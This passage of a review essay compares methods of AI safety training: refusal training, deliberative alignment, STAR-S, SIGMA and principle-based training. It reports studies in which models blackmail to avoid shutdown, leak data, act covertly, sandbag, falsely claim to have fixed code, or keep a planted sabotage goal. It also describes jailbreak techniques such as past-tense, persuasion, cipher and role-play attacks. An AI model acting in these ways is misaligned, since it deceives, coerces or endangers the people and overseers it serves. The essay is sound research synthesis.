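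This fits the item rule from the invented example, in which a model learns to refuse whenever a dangerous item is named. But a plot of one layer is weak evidence about what the whole network computes, and the result seems to conflict with the claim that the model has the knowledge to recognise the disguised requests as harmful. Both can be true if the knowledge is in the weights but the model doesn't use it while reading the request. Wang and colleagues take that view, and their remedy is to train the model to reason from written guidelines before it answers.

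Their comparisons suggest that the shortcut isn't inevitable. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had Meta's full post-training, failed on 2% of web jailbreaks and none of the cipher requests, but on 21% of past-tense requests and 32% of persuasive ones. Two methods that train the internal representations directly brought all four rates to 4% or less. So refusal training on a few thousand examples is a poor proxy for developers' actual post-training, and methods other than training on reasoning can also prevent many of these failures.

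### From written refusals to tool calls

Giving the model tools changes the setting even when the request is still stated plainly. A model that has mostly learnt how to begin a written refusal may have learnt little about whether to make a tool call, which begins with different tokens.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 296 harmful tasks. Each task came with the address of a relevant web page and a tool for opening it. The models opened the page for between 8% and 90% of the harmful tasks. When the user asked only for a summary of the same page, they opened it at least 95% of the time, so all seven distinguished between the requests to some extent. In 33.6% of the cases where a model opened the page for a harmful task, it also refused in writing. Opening a page does no harm in itself, so a refusal afterwards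 may be good enough, but if the tool sent money or deleted files, the refusal would come too late. Mistral-7B opened the page least often, for 8% of the harmful tasks, but it wasn't the safest model, because it gave harmful answers from memory in another 60%.

The researchers also rewrote 147 of the tasks to find out what the models were responding to. Replacing the harmful action, such as explaining how to produce something, with a neutral one changed the rate of calls by 19 percentage points on average. Replacing the harmful topic changed it by 8. A model that followed the item rule would respond mainly to the topic, so most of these models had learnt something better than a list of dangerous things. The results varied widely between models, from 40 points for one Llama model to a small effect in the opposite direction for Mistral-7B.

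Nawal and colleagues fine-tuned models only on written refusals, with no tool calls in the examples. In the three cases where the model could still use tools for harmless work, it made fewer harmful tool calls than before, but still made some. This is direct evidence that the effect of training on example answers partly carries over to a new setting, although each model was trained only once.

Other studies find larger gaps. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare how five models behaved in chat and with tools. In the worst case, a model with tools carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. In four of the five models, the internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, so a weak refusal signal can't be the whole explanation.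 *Mind the GAP* (2026) focuses on runs in which a model refuses in writing but makes the forbidden tool call anyway. Unlike harmful text, which a reader can ignore, a tool call may have permanent effects.

### Claude 4 as an office agent

In the agentic misalignment evaluation, where no user asks for harm, Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of runs, and Claude Opus 4 did so more often. In a typical case that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model recognised the ethical problem, writing in its reasoning that using the affair "could be considered blackmail". It went ahead because being shut down would stop it from serving American interests.

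Anthropic considered three explanations. Its training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded this conduct. Training for other abilities, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Lastly, the safety training might have had a gap in its coverage of agents, so the model fell back on what it had learnt in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues now attribute the conduct largely to this gap. They think the model treats the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go, and in much science fiction an AI facing shutdown fights back.

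One test of this idea changed the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Apparently, safety training had linked good behaviour to a character called Claude, and under another name the model relied more on its general idea of how an AI behaves. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so losing the character can explain only part of the misbehaviour. A new name also makes the prompt less like the training examples, which could weaken the effect of safety training without any change of character.

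In a stronger test, the researchers changed what the model would fall back on by training a base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, none written to resemble the evaluation. They then gave it the same generic chat training as a comparison model. Its misalignment rate was considerably lower than the comparison model's. This shows that ideas about AI acquired from documents affect the behaviour, as the fallback account predicts, but not that they originally caused it, because good stories might also counteract a tendency that came from somewhere else.

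Anthropic's case against the other two explanations rests mainly on RL runs in which the model's behaviour kept improving even without the new training data. The researchers used only harmlessness environments in those runs because these were the most likely to help. The improvement is evidence against the idea that harmlessness training rewarded blackmail. The runs provide little evidence about whether training for coding or other abilities had made the behaviour worse, since they didn't include environments for those abilities.

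### Training on examples close to the test

Anthropic tested whether the problem was a gap in the training examples by adding examples that resembled the evaluation, but this only reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal finds an unethical way to reach it. A judge model then selected about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the AI declined to act unethically, which Anthropic used for SFT. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model had the same blind spot as Claude.

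The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Anthropic's diagnosis. The new examples had the right setting, the right kind of temptation and the right action every time, yet two thirds of the misbehaviour remained, so a lack of similar examples can't have been the only cause.

Underdetermination may explain this. In many of these transcripts, the AI did its work and ignored the opportunity for blackmail. Such a transcript fits "do the assigned task", "overlook what the emails reveal" and "don't blackmail people" equally well, but only the last rule helps a model that has noticed the affair and is deciding what to do about it. When the researchers obtained answers in which the AI discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%, although the actions were the same.

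Even success on the evaluation could be misleading. Anthropic also ran an automated audit, in which a language model looks for misbehaviour across a much wider range of situations. Training on scenarios like those in the evaluation didn't reduce misalignment on this held-out audit. A developer who looked only at the evaluation would have believed the model was safer, and the evaluation would no longer have been a useful warning sign.

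Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on synthetic scenarios of this type, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from those examples, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, which had no such training. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models differed in many other ways.

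### Removing bad examples

Another way to improve a training set is to remove whatever teaches the bad behaviour, but several studies from 2026 found that this works much less well than one would expect.

Dixit's study of agents fine-tuned on synthetic transcripts, in which removing the harmful steps made almost no difference, also included transcripts that were harmless from the start. These are the rates at which Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information, over 1,000 runs each:

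| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Written with harmful steps, which were then removed | 24.6% |
| Written with harmful steps | 24.9% |

About half of the increase came from training on any Gemini transcripts, even harmless ones. The rest came from the instruction to write harmful steps, and it remained after those steps were removed. Dixit concludes that the tendency is spread through the whole transcript, perhaps in the order of the calls or the choice of tools. The tendency can't have been hidden in reasoning, because the transcripts contained none.

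Dixit calls this a form of phantom transfer, a term from *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). That paper showed that a model can pass on a preference through ordinary-looking answers, and that the preference survives 11 defences applied to the data, including rewriting every answer with another model. In a study of agents, *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang and colleagues (2026) added a language model as a second filter on their data. The filter removed one of 1,200 transcripts, and the unsafe behaviour didn't decrease. However, repeated runs varied a great deal, and in one student model unsafe behaviour rose from 8.8% to 27.8% when that transcript was removed.

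In these experiments, researchers planted the tendency on purpose, or at least asked for harmful steps. Rosser and Lee studied habits that arise in normal training in *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* (2026, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda). They fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 of its own SFT examples, scored each example for its likely contribution to a habit, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. About 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but removing the 2,500 highest-scoring examples didn't make the model use such phrases any less. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same habits.

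Rosser and Lee's scoring methods did work in one test. When the researchers mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice into 6,000 harmless conversations, a language model found 97% of the bad ones. Removing what it flagged cut broader misbehaviour from 18.7% to zero. Filtering worked there because the behaviour came from a separate batch of data. Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the other habits belong to an assistant character that the trained model had learnt before SFT, and that almost any chat data will bring it out.

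Refusal was the exception, because it depended on particular examples. The model refused less when the examples that contributed to refusal were removed, and refusal returned when they were added back. Training on code alone didn't produce it. The model seems to learn refusal from specific examples, which may be why refusal is mostly limited to situations that resemble them. The experiments used a small model and a shortened form of training, so the difference between refusal and the other habits may not look the same in a full-scale run.

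Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) also examines blackmail. The same team had earlier found, in *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the finished versions on safety tests, so they looked for the cause in SFT. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data and fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on them, changing only which model had written the responses. The fine-tuned model blackmailed when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were Olmo's originals.

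They then changed smaller groups of responses. For 540 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's response involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's responses to these prompts with Olmo's was enough to remove the blackmail, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Apparently the remaining Gemini responses were enough to cause it. Even refusals could pass on the tendency to blackmail. The researchers started with Olmo's responses and substituted Gemini's for 89 harmful or sensitive prompts that one of the models had refused. This changed less than 1% of the data, but blackmail increased.

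This complicates Anthropic's account. If Gemini 3 Flash blackmailed simply because it fell back on its pretraining, it should have been just as likely to do so after training on Olmo's responses, which have nothing to do with office agents either. One explanation that fits both companies' results is that pretraining supplies a range of characters and the style of the SFT responses selects among them. Google DeepMind lists this among its hypotheses, but its experiments don't rule out the more ordinary explanation that the model generalised from milder forms of the same behaviour. Olmo itself hardly ever noticed the chance to blackmail, so its responses may merely have made Gemini less likely to notice it. That seems to be a minor factor, because the model trained on them noticed the chance only slightly less often than the others, and was the least likely to take it when it did.

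The same finding suggests another reason why Anthropic's 10,000 transcripts helped so little. The transcripts were on-policy, meaning that the model being trained had written them itself. That model misbehaved in 22% of runs, and the judge removed only those runs. If a tendency can survive in transcripts that show only good behaviour, training the model on them may leave much of that tendency in place.

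## The case for training on reasoning traces

Supporters of training on reasoning traces want language models to apply rules to cases their training didn't cover, as a person who understands a rule can. A request for help frightening a former partner may not resemble any training example, but a model that reasons before answering can write down what the user wants and the rule against helping people hurt others, then conclude that it should refuse. If this works, the developer no longer needs an example for every way of disguising a harmful request and every set of tools the model might be given.

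The model can also write its own training data. OpenAI argues in its full paper on deliberative alignment that this will matter more as models improve, because fewer people will be qualified to label the answers. OpenAI would rather have those people evaluate the finished model, which it wants to be "right for the right reasons".

There is some evidence that giving models more time to reason helps on its own. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while under attack, without having trained them against those attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although there were "important exceptions".

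### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI begins with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, using no safety data at all. It then takes these steps:

1. The developer takes a request, such as one for help with a burglary, and puts the relevant part of the model spec in front of it.
2. The model writes a reasoning trace and an answer with the rules in view.
3. A judge, which is another language model that sees the rules, scores the result, and the developer discards the examples with low scores.
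4. The developer deletes the rules from the remaining examples, which leaves the request, the trace and the answer.
5. SFT trains the model to produce the trace and the answer from the request alone.
6. In a final stage of RL, the model responds to further requests and the judge's scores serve as the reward.

A full set of policies is long, as Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. Keeping it in the prompt permanently would be simpler, but it would slow down every reply, and the model might overlook the relevant passage.

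Training a model to behave without a text as it behaved with it is known as context distillation. Let $s$ be the relevant part of the spec, $p$ the request, $z$ a trace of $K$ tokens and $r$ an answer of $L$ tokens. The model first samples the example with the spec in view:

$$(z, r) \sim P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s, p)$$

Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trace}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{K} \log P(z_t \mid p, z_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P(r_t \mid p, z, r_{<t})$$

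The second sum is the ordinary SFT loss, except that the model now conditions on the trace when it predicts the answer. The first sum is new. The spec $s$ influenced the sampling but doesn't appear in the loss, so the model has to predict text that depends on rules that aren't in its input.

Suppose the trace contains the sentence "The policy lets me explain how locks work". To use illustrative numbers, the model might give the word "lets" a probability of 0.9 with the policy in its context, but only 0.3 without it, because it then has no basis for predicting "lets" rather than "forbids". At 0.3, the word adds 1.20 to the loss, and this falls to 0.11 only when the model has learnt what the policy permits. In ordinary SFT on a bare refusal, the training text contains no word that states what the policy permits.

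Refusal training is shallow partly because it acts mostly on the refusal's opening words. When 300 words of reasoning come before a four-word refusal, most of the training acts on the reasoning instead. But the answer is then only a little over 1% of the text, so a model could learn to write excellent traces and still make mistakes in going from trace to answer.

OpenAI compared o1, which it trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. o1 resisted more of the jailbreaks in the StrongREJECT benchmark and refused fewer of the harmless requests in XSTest, which tests for over-refusal. Safety training often improves one of these results at the expense of the other. OpenAI also reports strong generalisation to safety scenarios outside the training distribution. When it tested the two stages separately, it found that SFT gives the model a strong tendency to reason about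 safety and that RL refines this reasoning.

However, o1 differed from the other three models in far more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the traces. The blogger Zvi adds in *On Deliberative Alignment* that people designed these jailbreaks against models without such reasoning, and that new ones would target the reasoning itself.

### A direct comparison with refusal training

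Wang and colleagues kept the harmful instructions the same and changed only the responses the model learnt to write. They gave GPT-4o the instructions and guidelines to reason in several steps, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on the score. One model checked that each trace followed the guidelines, and a second checked that the answer was a refusal. They then removed the guidelines and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on the traces and answers.

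Averaged over the four disguises, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against the 8B model, compared with 61% after ordinary refusal training. For the 70B model, the figures were 15% and 69%. Requests framed as a cipher never succeeded, and jailbreak text from the web succeeded 4% of the time. Past-tense requests still worked in 17% to 19% of cases, and persuasion in 38% to 44%.

More data also helped, although adding more refusals had not reliably done so. Increasing the harmful instructions from 800 to 5,000, along with more harmless ones, lowered the 8B model's failure rate on persuasion from 72% to 44%.

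These guidelines mainly describe how to reason and don't set out a policy on what to refuse. This supports OpenAI's first explanation for the failures of ordinary training, that models have no time to think, more than its second, that they never see the standard. The evidence doesn't fully separate the two explanations, because GPT-4o's traces also include its own judgements about what is harmful.

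A further experiment used PAIR, an attack that refines a jailbreak over repeated attempts. It succeeded 68% of the time against the trace-trained 8B model and 58% against the 70B model. Wang and colleagues noticed that most of the successful attacks set up an imaginary role or scenario, so they added a guideline about this to the prompt, and the rates dropped to 14% and 4%. For the refusal-trained models, the same guideline left the 8B model's rate at 96% and lowered the 70B model's only from 94% to 84%. So training on traces had made the models much better at using a rule that wasn't in their training. But the researchers wrote the rule after looking at the attacks, and a developer can't do that for an attack nobody has tried.

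The experiments also show how a trace can fail. In a version of the method without reflection or scores, one model wrote that a request to plan a violent protest was "concerning", then explained how to do it, because the jailbreak prompt called for an answer as an unrestricted AI. With reflection and scoring steps added, the model rated such answers more harshly, but it sometimes gave a score of 0.0 and complied anyway, so the researchers had to add an explicit instruction to refuse based on the score. On the smaller dataset, these additions cut the success rate of web jailbreaks from 30% to 11% and then to 4.5%. The rate with bare refusals was 31.5%, so reasoning in steps alone had barely helped against these jailbreaks, though it cut the rate for ciphers from 50% to 2.5%.

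Some defences work better than training on reasoning against jailbreaks that use persuasion. When Wang and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3 8B Instruct, these jailbreaks still worked 26% of the time, down from 32%. The two methods that train internal representations directly reduced this to 4% or less. The helpfulness tests covered coding, mathematics and tool use, so they wouldn't show whether a model had started to refuse harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

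### Where the traces come from

OpenAI's training data are private, so other researchers have built their own. *STAR-1* (2025) drew on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write a safety policy for each of eight categories of harm. GPT-4o sorted 41,000 instructions into these categories. For example, it put a request for a deceptive email to steal bank details under privacy. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 then received each instruction with its policy and wrote a trace and an answer. The final dataset has only 1,000 examples.

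Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-S*, argue against training on another model's reasoning traces, because models that all give safe answers can reason in very different ways, and it's hard to know beforehand which way will resist an unfamiliar attack. Their method instead trains a model on traces it generates itself. The model receives a request, a set of rules and the opening of a bad line of reasoning, taken from its own earlier attempt without the rules, and must correct that reasoning. If it fails, the researchers add a hint that the request is harmful and the opening may be flawed, and it tries again. A classifier then selects the traces in which the model refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one.

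The researchers then fine-tune the original model on the recovered traces and answers, leaving the flawed openings out of the loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce them. The improved model writes the data for the next round. After two rounds, these were the shares of safe responses, averaged over six jailbreak benchmarks:

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.9% | 20.8% |
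| No further training, rules in the prompt | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| STAR-1 | 56.6% | 62.5% |
| Context distillation with the same rules | 81.1% | 87.4% |
| STAR-S | 93.6% | 94.2% |

Putting the rules in the prompt alone raised the score from about 20% to 84%. Plain context distillation reached about the same score without the rules in the prompt, as expected from the loss above. STAR-S's further gains must have come from the flawed openings, the hints and the second round.

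The extra gain was greatest on CodeChameleon, a benchmark that encrypts the request and embeds it in a programming task. With STAR-S, 90% of one model's responses and 95% of the other's were safe, compared with 61% and 66% with context distillation. This is good evidence of transfer to unfamiliar encodings. STAR-1 scored only 24% and 13% on the same benchmark, but that comparison is less fair because STAR-S trained on 5,000 safety examples from WildJailbreak, a collection built around jailbreaks, while STAR-1 had a fifth as many examples.

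Reasoning did not protect these models by itself, and its benefit seems to depend on what they reason about. Before any safety training, both could reason at length but failed on nearly four in five jailbreaks. Removing the reasoning raised the DeepSeek model's score from 21.9% to 58.9%, slightly above what STAR-1 achieved, though it raised Qwen3's only to 25.0%.

That leaves open whether rules are the best material to reason from. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues note that researchers have studied deliberative alignment much less in open models, which usually reason less well than OpenAI's. They compare detailed rules with worked cases and propose training models to reason from both, as a court uses precedents as well as statutes. They report that models trained this way resist attacks better and refuse fewer harmless requests.

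### Training against covert behaviour

A disguised request for bomb instructions is a new form of a familiar harm. In 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tried deliberative alignment on a problem further from refusal training, that of agents deceiving the people they work for. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses covert actions as a stand-in for scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. It defines covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task.

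They wrote a short spec for the purpose. Its first rule forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Other rules require the model to report violations, to assume that a doubtful action is a violation, and to refuse and alert someone if it can't comply. One rule requires the model to apply the spec just as strictly in unfamiliar situations.

The training covered only a narrow set of environments, in which the model could gain something by secretly breaking a rule. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the 26 test evaluations also covered other kinds of misconduct, including sabotage and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). The tests included more than 180 environments, with settings ranging from software engineering to game theory, and different researchers built them independently.

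In settings that the training did not include, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction for each. Part of this reduction may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested, since training also made both more likely to say so.

In some of the remaining failures, the model acted covertly without considering the spec. A model can fail this way even if it follows a rule whenever it thinks of it. In other failures, the model discussed the spec but acted covertly anyway, and in a very few it invented new principles or badly misrepresented the existing ones.

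The improvement was much smaller in ordinary chat. OpenAI's internal test uses conversations that resemble real use more closely, in which a model might, for instance, claim to have fixed a user's code when it hasn't. Anti-scheming training cut deception on this test from 31.4% to 14.2%, so nearly half of it remained. The two tests measure deception differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI says it doesn't fully understand the gap between them.

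### A model that supplies its own tasks and judgements

In deliberative alignment, the model writes the reasoning traces, but the developer supplies the requests. In *SIGMA*, a method from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, the model writes both (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, a model spec adapted from Claude's constitution, a list of 12 domains such as medicine and engineering, and descriptions of three sources of trouble: a user with bad intentions, untrustworthy instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, and a temptation for the model to protect its own goals or avoid oversight.

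The model first wrote short contrasts between good and bad conduct and turned them into 935 starting scenarios. Working as an agent, it then developed each scenario into pairs of tasks that differ in one decisive fact. For example, the agent in the scenario might have proper authorisation for its next action in only one of the two tasks. The model also wrote a checklist for grading each task.

These pairs directly address underdetermination, because two nearly identical prompts that call for different actions can distinguish the intended rule from a cruder one, at least for the fact that differs between them.

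The same model checked each pair before accepting it. A sample good answer had to pass the checklist, and sample bad answers had to fail it. The checklist and the good answer also had to agree with the spec. Finally, the model attempted both tasks, and at least one attempt had to fall short, since the model learns nothing from a task it already handles perfectly. When a pair failed a check, the model received feedback and revised it. This process produced 7,137 pairs, or 14,274 prompts.

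For SFT, the model wrote 16 traces and answers to each prompt with the spec in view. It graded every answer on each of the spec's eight sections and on the task's checklist. The researchers dropped a prompt if no answer satisfied all eight sections. Otherwise, they kept the satisfying answer with the best checklist score, along with its trace. As in deliberative alignment, they then fine-tuned the model on these traces and answers without the spec in view.

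All of the training examples were single exchanges in chat. On the agentic misalignment evaluation, with its tools and long email threads, the results were as follows:

| Training of Qwen 3.6-27B | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 79.1% |
| STAR-1, with added harmless examples | 27.2% |
| Deliberative alignment, SFT only | 11.6% |
| SIGMA, SFT only | 3.8% |

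With SIGMA, blackmail fell from 92.3% of runs to 9.0%, leaking from 73.3% to zero and lethal actions from 71.7% to 2.3%. RL on the same tasks gave a higher average rate of these behaviours than SFT. The improvement was smaller on AgentHarm, where a user asks for something harmful. The harm score fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while the score on harmless tasks stayed the same.

The table supports deliberative alignment at least as strongly as it supports SIGMA. Training on the model's own traces removed most of the misbehaviour, even with simple prompts that the model had generated without the spec or any checking. This training used no judge, because in a pilot every answer written with the spec in view had already passed. SIGMA's further gain could come from its harder tasks or from choosing the best of 16 answers when the baseline had only one, and the comparison doesn't separate these.

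Differences of a few points between the rates are probably noise. When Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of data, the rate was 9.8% when they developed each starting scenario once, 1.1% when they did so twice, 3.3% for four times and 3.8% for eight. More data shouldn't make a model worse. The 9.8% rate is still impressive, since it required only about an eighth of the full dataset.

The test's long context, tools and need for many steps were all new to the model. The temptation was less new, because one of SIGMA's three sources of trouble was a model that could protect its own goals. But Anthropic's 10,000 transcripts of Claude resisting temptation were even closer to the evaluation, and they lowered Claude's rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Unlike those transcripts, SIGMA's examples include reasoning traces that discuss the relevant sections of the spec, and the fine-tuned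 model also discusses them during the evaluation. Much of the gain disappears when the researchers stop the model from thinking. However, the two studies used different models and data, so the traces may not be the whole explanation.

SIGMA also tests a worry that Zvi raised about deliberative alignment: if a model judges its own outputs during training, any mistakes it starts with could become entrenched. The model that judged the answers had itself misbehaved in 79% of runs, yet its judgements were good enough to bring the rate down to 3.8%. Apparently it could recognise bad conduct with the spec in view long before it could reliably avoid it. The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* had argued that this should be possible, since a model only needs to understand a rule to train itself to follow it. The result doesn't resolve the worry about mistakes that the model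 can't recognise even when it reads the spec. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies the model's own interpretation of the spec, including any flaws in it.

### Copied reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces still trains the model to reproduce text, even though that text gives reasons. A critic may therefore say that the model learns only to sound thoughtful, much as refusal training teaches it to begin with "I'm sorry".

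Astral Codex Ten compares this with a history teacher who graded pupils' written reflections on how they had done their homework. The pupils described careful work with primary sources when they had actually used Wikipedia. A sufficiently capable model might likewise write its trace to satisfy the grader. The post gives two reasons why the problem isn't yet so bad. First, OpenAI selects traces only for the SFT stage and doesn't grade them during RL, which reduces the incentive to write them for show. Second, current models need their traces to think as well as they do.

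The objection is sound in theory. Suppose every example contains the reasoning "the policy forbids this, so I should refuse". A model that consults the policy before deciding will produce this text, but so will one that decides from some surface feature of the request and then writes the justification. The traces rule out many bad ways of reaching the answer, but they don't rule out justifying a decision already made.

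A related danger, according to *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026), is that training on traces built from explicit rules can create a rigid link between recalling a rule and refusing. If someone asked about an old grenade in the attic, a model with this habit would recall the weapons policy and refuse for that reason alone. The paper proposes letting the model look up the rules with a tool when it decides it needs them.

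Several results are hard to explain if the models have learnt only a style of wording. The models that Wang and colleagues trained on traces made good use of a guideline they had never seen, while the refusal-trained ones hardly did. STAR-S held up against encrypted requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared fine-tuning with and without reasoning on three small open models and found that the training method, and not only the safety data, determines how a model computes a refusal. The different computation isn't necessarily better, but it is evidence that training on traces changes more than how the answers are worded.

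However, models sometimes act against their own reasoning traces, like the model that scored its own answer 0.0 for safety and gave it anyway, or the agents that discussed the anti-scheming spec and then broke it. A student model can also pick up its teacher's weaknesses by imitating its traces. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained a 14-billion-parameter student on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the student's score on general tests fell by 48% to 57%. Larger teachers did less damage, but they didn't reliably produce safer students, even though their own answers were safer.

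### Unsafe behaviour left over from the base model

In the same study, Pathmanathan and Huang trained six student models on traces from seven teachers, using the 41,000 instructions collected for STAR-1, and tested them on three sets of jailbreaks. To examine the failures that remained, they sampled eight responses to each harmful request. In a large share of the cases where a student had failed on a single attempt, more than half of its eight responses were safe. The students had learnt to reason about safety, but whether they acted on that reasoning depended partly on chance.

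Pathmanathan and Huang suspected that the unsafe responses came from the original student model, before it had trained on any traces. To check, they ran each response through both versions of the student and compared the internal states at the last token. These states were more alike on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The researchers therefore select, from the eight responses, the one whose internal states are least similar between the two versions.

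The rule needs no judge. It reduced the success rate of attacks by 28%, 31% and 35% on the three benchmarks, whereas picking at random changed almost nothing. The rule also lowered mathematics scores by 8% and general knowledge scores by 11%. After a further stage of RL, it still reduced successful attacks by 22%, 35% and 48%, so RL had not removed the problem.

This is good evidence that the students remain inconsistent, but weaker evidence about the cause. Training on traces mainly teaches a model to deliberate and refuse, so the trained version will differ most from the original when it does those things. Any response that complies would then look more like the original model, whether or not the original's habits produced it. The students were also small (0.5 to 14 billion parameters), and they learnt from other models' traces, whereas OpenAI's models and SIGMA's learnt from their own.

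Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether anti-scheming training could remove a hidden goal that a model already had. They first trained o4-mini to secretly aim to sabotage its successor, which made it more likely to act covertly even in tasks unrelated to that goal. The anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the goal, but when the researchers searched harder for failures, they still found cases in which the model broke the spec to pursue it.

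Zvi had predicted this kind of trouble, arguing that deliberative alignment works well for an AI that is trying to follow the rules but makes mistakes, while an AI with the wrong aims will only use the extra thought to pursue them better. The o4-mini result is milder than he predicted, since the training made a model with a bad goal behave much better. But the researchers did not have the model try to resist the training, which a model that understood what was happening might do.

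## The case for teaching the principles behind the behaviour

Anthropic agrees with OpenAI that a model shouldn't have to infer the standard behind its example answers, but the methods it now favours don't depend on private reasoning. Anthropic thinks a model generalises well when it has learnt why an action is right. The model can learn this from explanations in the example answers, or from articles and stories used in training before any example answers. Those reasons still apply when the model has a chance to blackmail Kyle, a situation that none of the examples cover.

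Kutasov and colleagues' overall impression from many experiments is that teaching the principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best. Other groups have tried similar methods with mixed results.

### Answers that give reasons

Training on 10,000 transcripts in which Claude had resisted temptation lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues then changed how Claude wrote its responses to the same kind of scenario by adding an instruction to the system prompt, the text that sets up the model's role before a conversation starts. They deleted the instruction before training. The most effective instruction was to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They again kept only transcripts in which Claude behaved well, and training on these cut the rate to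 about 3%.

Two published extracts show the difference. In one, written without the extra instruction, Claude is assessing a damaged propeller and competing with a rival AI for future repair work. In emails, staff suggest sabotaging the rival. Claude discusses the repair at length, then rejects sabotage in a sentence. In the other, written with the instruction, Claude could falsify performance data. It lists several reasons not to, calls the performance metric inadequate, and decides to complain through proper channels. Claude makes the right choice in both, but explains it at much greater length in the second.

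The amount of data doesn't explain the improvement, because the results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts. Enlarging the better dataset from about 29 million to 85 million tokens lowered the rate further, to about 1%.

Anthropic concludes that a model learns more from good reasoning than from good actions alone. Another possible explanation is that the instruction to oppose deception gave the model that wrote the responses fewer bad tendencies to pass on. Several studies have found that a writer's bad tendencies can survive in transcripts that show only good behaviour. Training on the better responses with their explanations removed could help distinguish these explanations, but Kutasov and colleagues don't report such a test.

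### Advice on other people's dilemmas

The researchers also wanted training data that looked less like the test. In their "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces a dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid must get human approval for any automated defence that could affect more than 10% of the network. Attackers are exploiting the delay, and the architect asks what the limit should be. Claude declines to name a number and says the people responsible for the grid should decide. It also asks what caused an earlier outage and suggests automating only actions that are easy to reverse.

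Anthropic's six-step pipeline for this dataset, which starts from sections of the constitution, has Claude revise its own work twice. In the fourth step, it improves the user's message, for instance by removing background that a real user wouldn't bother to give. In the last, it rewrites its answer to match the relevant section of the constitution as closely as possible. The researchers left out each of these two steps in turn to see how much it mattered. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

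| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with stated reasons | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without the improved user messages | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

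Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. The advice-trained model also had the best overall score on Anthropic's broader audit, where training on the scenarios had not helped. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because a model that had only learnt to recognise the test would not improve on the audit.

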